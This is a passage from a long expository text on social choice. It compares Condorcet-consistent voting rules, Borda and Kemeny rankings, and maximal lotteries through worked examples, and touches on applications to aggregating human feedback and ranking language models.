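A beats B and wins the cycle that remains without B, while D beats A and wins the cycle that remains without A. A rule immune to both spoilers and stealers must therefore keep A and D as joint winners, as Split Cycle does. Ranked Pairs picks only D, which makes B a spoiler for A. The other four rules pick only A, which makes A a stealer. Holliday and his co-authors proved in 2022 that no rule that treats all judges and all options alike can be immune to both and also pick a single winner whenever all the margins differ.

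### Copies and inferior options

If a group counts only first choices, two similar options split their supporters, and a less popular option can win. Tideman introduced independence of clones to rule this out. Clones are options that every judge ranks next to one another, though not necessarily in the same order. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether any of the clones wins or which of the other options win.

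Minimax fails this test. Suppose three near-copies, B1, B2 and B3, replace B in the 42 ballots, and 14 judges rank them in each of the orders B1 B2 B3, B2 B3 B1 and B3 B1 B2. Each copy then loses to another copy by 14 votes. D's worst loss is still 6, so D wins under minimax, although the judges think no less of B than before. Under Schulze's rule the three copies tie for first place, and the panel only has to choose among them.

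Split Cycle and Schulze's rule are independent of clones, and so are Ranked Pairs and River with a suitable way of breaking ties. Nobody yet knows whether Stable Voting is. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows that Ranked Pairs, which proceeds in rounds, can be run so that its independence of clones is obvious in a precise sense, and that no procedure for Schulze's rule achieves this. The difference may matter for public trust.

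Adding a copy of an option can also change the winner when every judge ranks the copy below the original. Such a copy is easy to invent. In the 42 ballots without A, B wins under all six rules. Suppose that D's supporters propose E, an inferior version of B that all 42 judges rank below B. Most put E immediately below B, but three of the eleven who rank C first, B second and D third put E last. B then beats E by 42, D beats E by 10 and E beats C by 8. Ranked Pairs keeps these victories and then discards C's victory over D, because D beats E and E beats C. It keeps D's victory over B, so D wins. Under Split Cycle, B and D both win.

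River still picks B. It keeps only one loss for E, the unanimous one to B, so no chain starting from D can pass through E. Döring and her co-authors proved that adding an option that every judge ranks below some existing option never changes River's winner, provided that the tiebreaker also respects unanimous preferences. They call this property independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives, and they give counterexamples with at most five options to show that Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting lack it. Minimax also has the property. If every judge ranks E below B, E cannot beat any option by more than B does, so adding E never increases another option's worst loss.

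### Support that makes a winner lose

A rule satisfies positive involvement if a winner still wins when another judge joins and ranks it first. This is a much weaker requirement than participation, which no single-winner Condorcet method can satisfy on larger panels. Holliday and Pacuit do not mind failures of participation, where adding a judge who ranks x above y changes the winner from x to y. If that judge ranks other options above x and below y, the ballot also strengthens x's rivals and weakens the options that were holding y back. A ballot that ranks x first supports x unambiguously, so they argue that a rule that makes x lose because of such a ballot responds to it wrongly, even if judges never vote strategically.

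Ranked Pairs can do so. Suppose that 42 judges produce the victories in the middle column, and that two more judges then arrive with the ranking ADBC:

| Victory | 42 judges | 44 judges |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 12 | 14 |
| D over B | 10 | 12 |
| C over D | 8 | 6 |
| B over C | 6 | 8 |
| D over A | 4 | 2 |
| A over B | 2 | 4 |

With 42 judges, all six rules pick A. Ranked Pairs keeps C's victory over D, which gives a chain from A through C to D, so it discards D's victory over A. Adding two judges who put A first makes D the Ranked Pairs winner, because their rankings make B's victory over C larger than C's victory over D. Ranked Pairs then keeps B's victory over C and discards C's victory over D. This removes the chain from A to D, so it keeps D's victory over A.

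Minimax and Split Cycle satisfy positive involvement, and the other four rules do not. Holliday (2026) proved in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* that no Condorcet method can satisfy positive involvement, never pick a Condorcet loser, and leave only ties that one additional judge could break in favour of any of the tied options. The result still holds if independence of clones replaces the ban on Condorcet losers, or if breaking a tie may take any fixed number of additional judges. Minimax can pick a Condorcet loser, Ranked Pairs violates positive involvement, and Split Cycle leaves ties that no single judge can break. The proof needs five options and about 260 judges. With three options, Minimax meets all the conditions, and the case of four options is still open.

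The table brings the main properties together. An asterisk means that the property depends on a suitable tiebreaker when margins are equal.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Immune to spoilers | Positive involvement | Ignores options that are worse for everyone | One winner if all margins differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
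| Ranked Pairs | Yes* | No | No | No | Yes |
| River | Yes* | No | No | Yes* | Yes |
| Stable Voting | Unknown | No | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A panel that can accept more than one finalist has good reason to use Split Cycle. If it needs a single winner and outsiders can add options to the list, River is probably the safer choice, since neither clones nor deliberately inferior options can change its result. Minimax looks good in the table, but clones can change its result, which matters whenever several people propose similar options. It can also pick an option that loses to all the others.

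### A weaker form of independence

People weigh properties differently, so listing the properties of each rule does not settle which rule is best. A stronger argument for Split Cycle is that Ding and colleagues proved it is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions. The most important of these is a weaker version of Arrow's independence.

If x defeats y in one profile, the weaker version, Coherent IIA, requires x to defeat y in a second profile too if every judge ranks the two as before and the second profile's margins can be reached from the first's by removing options other than x and y and by reducing or deleting margins other than the one between x and y. The idea is that a chain of majorities from y back to x counts against x's defeat of y. If every such chain stays the same, weakens or disappears, a defeat that was justified before is still justified.

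The 42 ballots show how the condition separates the rules. Ranked Pairs puts D above B. Removing A adds no new argument against D, so D should stay above B, but Ranked Pairs then puts B above D. Schulze's rule puts B above D, and reverses them if C drops out. Under Split Cycle, D does not defeat B while C is present, because B beats C and C beats D, both by more than 4. Removing C breaks that chain, so D then defeats B. The condition allows this change because it protects defeats only when the contradictions stay the same or diminish.

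Two further conditions complete the characterization. If a majority prefers x to y and the two do not belong to a common cycle, x must defeat y. And if x does not defeat y, a new judge who ranks y above x must not create that defeat. The remaining conditions are modest:

- The rule treats all judges alike and all options alike.
- At least one option is always undefeated.
- Duplicating every ballot never cancels a defeat.
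- With only two options, additional support never harms an option.
- Two exactly opposite ballots cancel out.

The theorem's argument for Split Cycle depends on a condition about what counts as evidence. Under this condition, the judges' opinions of a third option can be a reason to doubt a majority for x over y, but never a reason to rank y above x. Someone who thinks that an option's record against all the others shows how good it is will reject the condition, and therefore the argument.

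### Ties, small panels and publishing the result

All these rules compare the sizes of victories, so equal margins cause ties, and small panels produce many equal margins. Seven judges can produce a three-option cycle with majorities of 4, 5 and 5, which has a single narrowest victory. With fewer than seven judges, or with eight, at least two of the victories must tie for narrowest, because each judge can vote with at most two of the three majorities. Every rule in this section then leaves at least two options tied. A committee of three or five with a three-option cycle therefore cannot pick a single winner with these rules and needs another way to decide.

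Ties become less common as panels grow, but only slowly. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) found that with random rankings, the chance of a tie under Minimax, Ranked Pairs or Schulze's rule is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, so halving it takes four times as many judges. Ties are also more common when a panel needs a rule for breaking cycles. In the elections analysed in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), the share of tied results was at least three times as high among those without a Condorcet winner as overall.

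A panel should therefore fix a tiebreaker in advance. One good method uses a single judge's ranking to order equal victories. The victory whose winner this judge ranks higher comes first, and if both have the same winner, the judge's ranking of the losers decides. This method preserves River's independence of clones and of inferior options. It also gives that judge extra influence, so it is fairer to choose the judge by lot. Alternatively, the panel can try every order of the equal victories and declare a tie among the options that win under at least one. For Ranked Pairs, finding these options can take far too long when there are many equal margins, but *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for River.

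A small difference between margins can decide the winner. On the 42 ballots, Minimax and Schulze's rule pick B because C's margin over D is 6 and D's margin over B is 4. If two of the seven judges who rank C immediately above D swapped those two options, all six rules would pick D. If the panel resampled its judges, D's margin over B would be larger than C's margin over D in about two out of five samples. A panel that represents a larger group should therefore run its chosen rule on every sample and report how often each option wins and how often the cycle appears.

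Since the choice of rule can decide the winner, the panel should announce the rule and the tiebreaker before anyone sees the ballots. Afterwards it should publish the table of margins, the cycles, the victories it set aside and the options that remain undefeated. River's tree is a convenient short justification. If C's supporters point out that C beat D by 24 to 18, the panel can reply that D beat A by 27 to 15 and A beat C by 26 to 16.

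B's supporters could defend their option in the same way. D beat B by 23 to 19, but B beat C by 25 to 17, and C beat D by 24 to 18. Holliday and Pacuit recommend announcing the undefeated options first and the tiebreaker's result separately, because an option that wins only through a tiebreaker has a weaker mandate than one that is the only undefeated option. If the panel in the example used River as its tiebreaker, it would announce that B and D were both undefeated and that D won the tiebreak.

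## The Borda and Kemeny rules

The rules in the previous section compare single victories, so several small margins can never together outweigh a larger one. Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule add margins together. Borda's rule adds up each option's margins and ranks the options by their sums. Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the whole ranking that overrides the smallest total margin.

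### Both rules on the 42 ballots

An option's Borda points count how often judges rank it above another option, so ordering the options by points gives the same result as ordering them by their summed margins:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Sum of margins | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 10 | −12 | 0 | 63 |
| **B** | −2 | – | 8 | −4 | 2 | 64 |
| **C** | −10 | −8 | – | 6 | −12 | 57 |
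| **D** | 12 | 4 | −6 | – | 10 | 68 |

Borda's ranking is D, B, A, C. Kemeny's is D, A, B, C, which overrides only C's victory over D. Any ranking with another option on top overrides at least twice as much:

| First place | Best ranking | Victories overridden | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D, A, B, C | C over D (6) | 6 |
| B | B, D, A, C | C over D (6), D over B (4), A over B (2) | 12 |
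| A | A, B, C, D | D over A (12), D over B (4) | 16 |
| C | C, D, A, B | A over C (10), B over C (8) | 18 |

Both rules choose B instead of D if A drops out. B's margins then sum to 4, while C's and D's each sum to −2. Kemeny's ranking becomes B, C, D, which overrides D's victory over B, the narrowest in the only remaining cycle. D falls from first place to last because A, which it beat by 12 votes, dropped out.

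Kemeny's rule does protect the order against some withdrawals. If the first or last option in its ranking drops out, the others stay in the same order. If a different order of the remaining options overrode less, the original ranking would have used it too. So a panel that finds D unavailable can move on to A. Borda's rule doesn't guarantee this. It ranks B second, but without D, A has a sum of 12 and B only 6. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, shows that a slightly weakened form of Arrow's independence singles out Kemeny's rule.

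### How copies of a losing option change the result

Borda's rule is very sensitive to clones. Suppose someone adds a copy of C, the option with the lowest sum, and half of the judges prefer the copy to the original. Every other option's margin over C now counts twice. A's sum rises from 0 to 10 and B's from 2 to 10, while D's falls from 10 to 4, although no judge has changed their mind about A, B or D.

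Even C can win. If all 42 judges rank the copy just below the original, C beats the copy unanimously, and its sum rises from −12 to 30. C would still win if only 33 judges preferred the original to the copy. The supporters of the least popular option can therefore win by proposing a slightly worse version of it.

Clones can change Kemeny's result too, though in this example it takes two copies of C. Any ranking with D first must then override the victories of all three versions of C over D, each by 6, for a total of 18. The ranking with A first, then B, then the three versions of C, and D last overrides only D's victories over A and B, which total 16, so A wins.

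### A Condorcet winner that Borda's rule rejects

Condorcet objected to Borda's method with an example of 81 voters and three candidates, which Young reproduces:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 30 |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 29 |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 10 |
| Jack, Peter, Paul | 10 |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 1 |
| Jack, Paul, Peter | 1 |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, so Paul wins under Borda's rule, with 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet complained that Borda's rule lets opinions about Jack decide between Peter and Paul. Kemeny's rule picks Peter because it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Moving that option to the top of a ranking can only reduce the total margin of the majorities that the ranking contradicts.

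Borda's rule has an advantage that Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, call consistency. If two panels separately pick the same winner, the combined panel also picks that winner. Scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place, have this property, and no Condorcet method does. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) lists this failure among the main objections to Condorcet methods.

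The 42 ballots can show why. Suppose a Condorcet method picks D from them. Suppose also that a second panel has twelve judges, of whom eight rank the options DCAB and four rank them CDAB. D beats every other option on the second panel, so the method must pick D there too. If the panels merge, C beats A by 2, B by 4 and D by 2, so the method must pick C.

Young and Levenglick avoid this conflict by applying consistency to whole rankings. If a rule gives both panels the same ranking, it must also give that ranking for the merged panel. In the example, Kemeny's rule gives DABC for the first panel and DCAB for the second. These rankings differ, so giving CDAB for the merged panel does not violate the condition. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's is the only rule that is consistent in this sense, treats all options alike, and respects the majority between neighbours in the ranking. The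 last condition means that y never comes immediately above x if most judges prefer x to y. If neighbours x and y are tied, swapping them gives another equally good ranking.

This advantage is modest for a panel that needs only a winner. If two groups of judges each choose D when they meet separately but C when they meet together, they will not care much that the groups' full rankings differed.

### Rankings as noisy reports of a true order

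Condorcet believed that voters are often trying to answer a question that has a right answer. Suppose that 100 judges choose between two options, each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, and the vote is 55 to 45. That result is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if the minority is. Young applies the same reasoning to rankings, with three assumptions:

- One ranking of the options is the true one.
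- Each judge orders any given pair correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2.
- Mistakes are independent, both between judges and between pairs.

If n judges compare every pair of m options, they make M = n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. Let s(R) be the number of these that agree with a ranking R. If R is the true ranking, the probability of the judges' answers is proportional to

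p^s(R) × (1 − p)^(M − s(R))

Since p is greater than 1/2, this is largest for the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. That ranking also overrides the smallest total margin, so Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to have produced the answers.

The value of p affects only how much more likely DABC is than the other rankings. Of the 252 comparisons the 42 judges make, 141 agree with DABC and 135 with BDAC, the best ranking with B on top. The judges' answers are therefore (p/(1 − p))⁶ times as probable under DABC as under BDAC. That is about eleven times if p is 0.6, but only about four times if p is 0.56, the share of comparisons that agree with DABC.

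If judges differ in accuracy and the panel knows each judge's probability p of being right, it should weight that judge's votes by log(p/(1 − p)). A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 per cent of the time.

One problem with these assumptions is that judges who made independent mistakes on each pair would sometimes give cyclic answers, which a ranking cannot contain. This is harmless, because excluding cyclic answers changes the probabilities by the same factor whichever ranking is true. Two more serious problems are that judges often share mistakes and that close pairs are harder to order than distant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that if judges are right less than half the time, a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

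Even if the model is right, the most likely ranking may not start with the option most likely to be best. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) notes that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best option more reliably. The probability that an option is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When p is only slightly above 1/2, this sum depends almost entirely on how many comparisons the option wins, which is its Borda score.

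In Condorcet's example, if all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, Paul is more likely than Peter to be the best candidate when p is 0.51, but less likely when p is 0.52 or more. The voters agree with the ranking Peter, Paul, Jack on 70 per cent of their comparisons, which suggests that p is about 0.7 and that Peter is more likely to be the best. Borda's advantage matters mainly for judges who do little better than guess.

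### Whether cycles should cancel out

The mathematician Donald Saari, Borda's best-known modern defender, argues that adding or removing a set of ballots that produces a perfect tie should not change the result. Condorcet's three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are such a set. Rules based on margins already let two exactly opposite ballots cancel out, and Saari wants three ballots that form a perfect cycle to cancel out too.

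This reverses the result for Condorcet's 81 voters. Their ballots contain ten complete cycles of the rankings Peter-Paul-Jack, Paul-Jack-Peter and Jack-Peter-Paul, and one complete cycle of the reverse rankings. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 48 voters who all put Jack last, of whom 28 prefer Paul and 20 prefer Peter. Peter's one-vote majority over Paul came entirely from the removed ballots, where he led 21 to 12.

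A similar calculation works for any table of margins. Let b(x) be the sum of x's margins and m the number of options. One part of x's margin over y is (b(x) − b(y))/m. The rest comes from cycles, which add nothing to any option's sum, because an option gains as much from one neighbour in a cycle as it loses to the other. The 42 ballots split as follows:

| Victory | Margin | Part from the sums | Part from cycles |
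|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| A over C | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B over C | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| C over D | 6 | −5.5 | 11.5 |
| D over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A over B | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The last column consists of the three cycles in the example: 7 votes around D, A, C; 2 around D, B, C; and 2.5 around D, A, B, C. Without them, C no longer beats D and A no longer beats B. The remaining majorities give the order D, B, A, C, which is Borda's ranking. Removing the cycles gives Borda's ranking for every profile, so anyone who thinks cycles should cancel out and the remaining majorities should decide has to accept Borda's rule.

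Condorcet's supporters can reply that the three ballots tie only when all three men are candidates. Two of the three voters in each of the ten cycles prefer Peter to Paul, and cancelling the ballots discards that information. If Jack withdrew, even Borda's rule would count all 81 votes and elect Peter by 41 to 40. Saari's supporters can answer that the same voters also compared both men with Jack, and that ignoring those comparisons discards information too.

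The reply is strongest when the list of options is partly accidental, because it is hard to see why an option that someone just happened to propose should override a majority between two others. When the list is fixed and contains every serious possibility, an option's record against all the others is better evidence of its overall standing.

### Judges who differ in values

The error model suits a panel trying to find out which policy would reduce crime most, one of Young's examples, but not judges who disagree about what matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for people who compare a chatbot's answers, who may disagree because some misjudge a common standard or because they hold different values. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues) calls the assumption of a true ranking problematic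 for such feedback.

If the 42 judges differ in values, the 24 who prefer C to D have not made a mistake. There is no true order for them to get right, so the argument from likelihood no longer supports Kemeny's rule. The rule can still be defended as a compromise because it picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the judges' rankings, which is how Kemeny arrived at it. Young takes this as a sign that the two views of voting can lead to the same method. But the rule gives every disagreement over a pair of options the same weight, whether a judge ranked the two next to each other or at opposite ends.

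Borda's rule takes these distances into account. The 24 judges who prefer C to D rank C an average of 1.7 places higher, while the 18 who prefer D rank D an average of 2.9 places higher. That totals 41 places for C and 52 for D, so D finishes 11 points ahead. If the number of places reflects the strength of a preference, D is the better compromise. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrower majority. They also report the usual criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

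However, the number of places between two options also depends on what else is on the list. A judge who ranks C first and D second may care far more about the difference than one who ranks two other options between them. For judges with different values, Borda's rule is therefore reasonable only if nobody with an interest in the result can add options. Neither rule protects minorities much. If 22 judges rank the options ABCD and the other 20 rank them DCBA, both rules return ABCD.

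Berker and colleagues suggest a way to choose between rules without assuming a true ranking. The panel repeatedly splits its judges into two groups at random, applies each rule to both groups, and adopts the rule whose two rankings disagree least on average. This favours rules whose results depend little on which judges happened to take part. The panel should first limit the choice to rules it could defend on other grounds, because a rule that simply listed the options alphabetically would always give both groups the same ranking.

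### The cost of finding Kemeny's ranking

Borda's rule needs only addition, whereas Kemeny's requires finding the best of all possible rankings. Four options have 24 rankings, ten have 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two quintillion. A program can avoid checking them one by one by finding the best order for every small set of options and using those results to find the best order for larger sets. Twenty options have about a million such sets, which an ordinary computer can handle. The number of judges makes little difference, because the search uses only the margins.

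Kemeny's ranking is harder to find for long lists of options. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007) point out in *How to Rank with Few Errors* that finding it is NP-hard even with four judges. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

Approximations are much easier to find if the judges have compared every pair. The best of the judges' own rankings never has more than twice as many disagreements as Kemeny's. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that Borda's ranking never has more than five times as many. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave an algorithm that can get as close to the minimum as one likes, but its running time rises very steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

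These guarantees apply to the number of disagreements, not to the winner. On the 42 ballots, Kemeny's ranking disagrees with 111 of the 252 comparisons and Borda's with 113. The ranking BDAC disagrees with 117, only about 5 per cent more than the minimum, but has a different winner. A panel with a short list should therefore compute the exact Kemeny ranking.

### Incomplete comparisons and the Unique Games Conjecture

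Annotators who compare thousands of chatbot answers can cover only a small fraction of the pairs. Kemeny's approach then means finding the order that agrees with the most available comparisons. Agreeing with at least half of them is easy, because for any order, either it or its reverse does so.

*Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011) proves that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result than a random ordering if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Roughly, it says that for a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

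Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result of Guruswami and colleagues therefore now depends only on P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no fast method can always distinguish a case in which some order agrees with 99 per cent of the comparisons from one in which no order agrees with more than 51 per cent. The same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 50. Nor can a fast method always keep the number of disagreements within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large the multiple. *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner, 2013), which did not rely on the conjecture, had ruled out only methods that guarantee more than 14/15 of the best possible agreement.

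This limit concerns the worst case, and many sets of comparisons are easier. If a set contains no cycle, a computer can quickly find an order that agrees with every comparison. If no option appears in more than three comparisons, a fast method guarantees at least 8/9 of the best possible agreement. The proof does not contradict Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's algorithm, because it applies when every pair has at least a fixed minimum share of the comparisons.

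Switching from Kemeny's rule to Borda's avoids the computation but doesn't solve the problem of missing comparisons, since an option that judges have compared mostly with weak rivals will have an inflated average. If a panel has too many options to compare every pair, it can use the incomplete comparisons to draw up a shortlist and then have the judges compare every pair on that list.

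## Choosing among the options in a cycle by lottery

Condorcet's three rankings leave A, B and C in the same position, so choosing a fixed winner would treat them unequally. A lottery that gives each option a one-in-three chance treats them equally and still produces a single result.

Most cycles are less symmetrical, and giving the options equal chances would ignore their differences. A panel that wants to draw lots needs a way to calculate the probabilities from the margins.

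### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. To compare two lotteries, one draws an option from each and looks up the margin between them. If p(x) is the probability of option x and m(x, y) is its margin over y, a lottery is maximal when, for every option y,

Σₓ p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0

It is enough to check single options, because the result against another lottery is an average of the results against the options in it.

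The condition describes the best way to play a game. Two players each name an option in secret, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. In a cycle, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who names the one that beats it, as in rock, paper, scissors, so it is safer to choose at random. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every game of this kind with finitely many options has an amount v such that one player can secure an average of at least v, and the other can prevent an average of more than v. Here both players have the same options and face the same payments, so neither can secure a profit, and v must be 0. A lottery that secures at least 0 against every option is maximal, so every profile has a maximal lottery.

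*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras, whose version, published in 1965, counts every victory equally. Three groups of researchers independently rediscovered it in the 1990s. In 1984, Fishburn proposed the version that uses the sizes of the margins.

For the 42 ballots, suppose that A gets no probability, and call the probabilities of the other options b, c and d. The lottery ties with B if C's losses to B cancel D's wins, so 8c = 4d. It ties with C if 8b = 6d. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, B gets 1/3, C gets 2/9 and D gets 4/9. The table checks this lottery against each option:

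| Opponent | Margin if B is drawn (6/18) | Margin if C is drawn (4/18) | Margin if D is drawn (8/18) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −2 | −10 | 12 | 44/18 |
| **B** | 0 | −8 | 4 | 0 |
| **C** | 8 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| **D** | −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with B, C and D and beats A by about 2.4 votes on average. Any lottery that gave A a chance of being chosen would lose to this one, and among lotteries that exclude A, only this one avoids losing to B, C or D. It is therefore the only maximal lottery. An odd number of judges guarantees a single maximal lottery, but an even number can allow several.

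C has the lowest Borda score but still gets a share, because it is the only option that beats D. A lottery without C would lose to D unless it always picked D, and D alone loses to C. A beats C by 10 votes but gets nothing, because D is the option most likely to be drawn and it beats A by 12. The shares depend heavily on the sizes of the victories. In Kreweras's version, A, C and D would get a third each and B nothing.

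### What these lotteries guarantee

A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1, since any lottery that sometimes draws another option would lose to it on average. An option with probability 0 can drop out without changing the result. A's withdrawal therefore doesn't change the lottery, although it changes the winner from D to B under Ranked Pairs, River, Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule. But if C drops out, D wins for certain, and B loses its one-in-three chance because C, which it beats, has gone.

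Clones do not affect the other options' chances. If the three copies B1, B2 and B3 from the earlier example replace B, each gets 1/9, and C and D keep their shares. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds for inferior copies, which do no better than the original against any opponent. The copy of B that let D win under Ranked Pairs would get no probability and would not change the lottery.

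Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions. The first applies Young and Levenglick's consistency condition to lotteries, so two panels that choose the same lottery must still choose it when they merge. Maximal lotteries meet this condition because merging panels adds their margins, and a lottery that loses to no other on either panel cannot lose on the sum. The second condition requires the rule to give a group of clones the same total probability as it would give a single option in their place, and to divide that probability as it would if the clones were the only options.

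No rule that names only a winner or a set of tied winners can meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes a few weaker properties, for example that adding one judge can always reduce several acceptable lotteries to one. Brandl and Brandt extended the proof from shares of an electorate to a definite number of judges. They also showed that the proof needs infinitely many possible options, since other rules meet the conditions when the number is finite.

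The previous section showed that a Condorcet method that picks D on both the panel of 42 and a second panel of twelve must pick C when the two merge. Maximal lotteries also give C probability 1 on the merged panel. This does not violate the condition, because the first panel's lottery was a mixture and only the second panel's gave D probability 1. Someone who found the original result strange may find this one just as strange.

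The lotteries also make the no-show paradox less severe. If one option is drawn from the lottery that includes a judge's ballot and another from the lottery without it, the judge is at least as likely to prefer the first draw as the second. When three judges with the ranking ABDC joined the 42, minimax switched from B to D, which all three liked less. The maximal lottery changes to 20 per cent for B, 7 for C and 73 for D. The newcomers prefer the new draw 30 per cent of the time and the old draw 30 per cent of the time. However, a newcomer who cares much more about getting B than about avoiding C would still have done better to stay away.

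### Drawing one judge at random

A simpler lottery is to draw one judge at random and use that judge's first choice. Economists call this random dictatorship. On the 42 ballots, it gives D a 43 per cent chance of winning, C 26 per cent, B 17 per cent and A 14 per cent.

The main advantage of drawing one ballot at random is that no judge has a reason to misreport, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. Gibbard's 1977 work implies that, with three or more options, only rules of this type both remove every incentive to misreport and never choose an option that every judge ranks below another. The judges' chances of being drawn may differ, but they cannot depend on the ballots.

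Under maximal lotteries, a judge can benefit from reporting a false ranking. With Condorcet's three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB), each option has a one in three chance of being chosen. If judge 2 reports CBA instead of BCA, C is certain to be chosen. Judge 2 benefits if they value C at more than the average of A and B.

Random dictatorship gives judges no reason to misreport their rankings, but it takes no account of compromises. In the simplified Burlington election, the Democrat beat both opponents by large majorities but had only 29 per cent of the first choices, and so would have the smallest chance of the three. An option that every judge ranked second would have no chance at all. A proposal that 41 of 42 judges considered disastrous would have a one in 42 chance of winning if the remaining judge ranked it first.

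The two methods also differ when there is no cycle. If 22 judges prefer X to Y and 20 prefer Y to X, the maximal lottery always picks X, while a randomly chosen judge picks Y 48 per cent of the time. Letting a random judge decide gives the minority a fair share of the results when a group makes many similar decisions, but in a single decision it has a nearly even chance of overruling the majority.

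### Chance in important decisions

Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a president by lot would be highly controversial, but they think a small group that often votes on where to meet might welcome a lottery. They also point out that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and regarded the practice as a mark of democracy.

Maximal lotteries would rarely leave an election to chance because, exact ties aside, they draw lots only when there is no Condorcet winner. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, one election out of 253 had no Condorcet winner. Even in simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen.

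This does not help a panel that does face a cycle and must make one important decision. A judge may like the probabilities and still prefer a certain, acceptable result to a gamble that includes a terrible one. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many decisions, but they cannot in a single draw. Such a panel should probably use one of the fixed rules, or at least remove unacceptable options before calculating the lottery.

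A lottery also makes it harder for the panel to account for its decision. If the panel draws C, it can explain why C had a 22 per cent chance, but only luck explains why C won instead of D. The 26 judges who prefer A to C may demand another draw, and since every option in a cycle has such opponents, the panel should rule out a second draw in advance. It should also publish the margins and probabilities beforehand and draw in public, since losers could otherwise suspect rigging.

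### Small changes in the margins

A few votes can change the probabilities sharply, sometimes in the wrong direction. Seven of the 42 judges rank C immediately above D. The table shows what happens if some of them swap the two:

| Judges who swap | C's margin over D | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 33% | 67 to 100% |
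| 4 | −2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two swaps increase C's chance of being chosen, even though the judges have moved C down their rankings. The lottery includes B partly to offset C, which B beats. As C's margin over D shrinks, a smaller chance for B is enough to do this, which allows a larger chance for C.

Khalaf and colleagues study the same problem for language models, treating users' comparisons as ballots. In one example, 80 per cent of English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, and the same share prefer 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Spanish speakers have the same preferences for 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, but 80 per cent of them prefer 3 to 1. Model 1 has a 100 per cent chance of being chosen if English speakers make up 51 per cent of users, but if they make up 49 per cent, models 1 and 3 each have a 49.5 per cent chance.

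They propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result across groups. In this example it gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3, and it wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons with any model in either language. Model 1 alone wins only 20 per cent of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. On real votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all of the probability. The robust lottery for four language groups divided the probability between Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models.

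The robust lottery is steadier because it does not depend on how large each group is, but this gives a small group as much influence as a large one. It can also reject an option that beats every other option in the population as a whole. Someone must also decide which groups to protect.

### Shares of time or money

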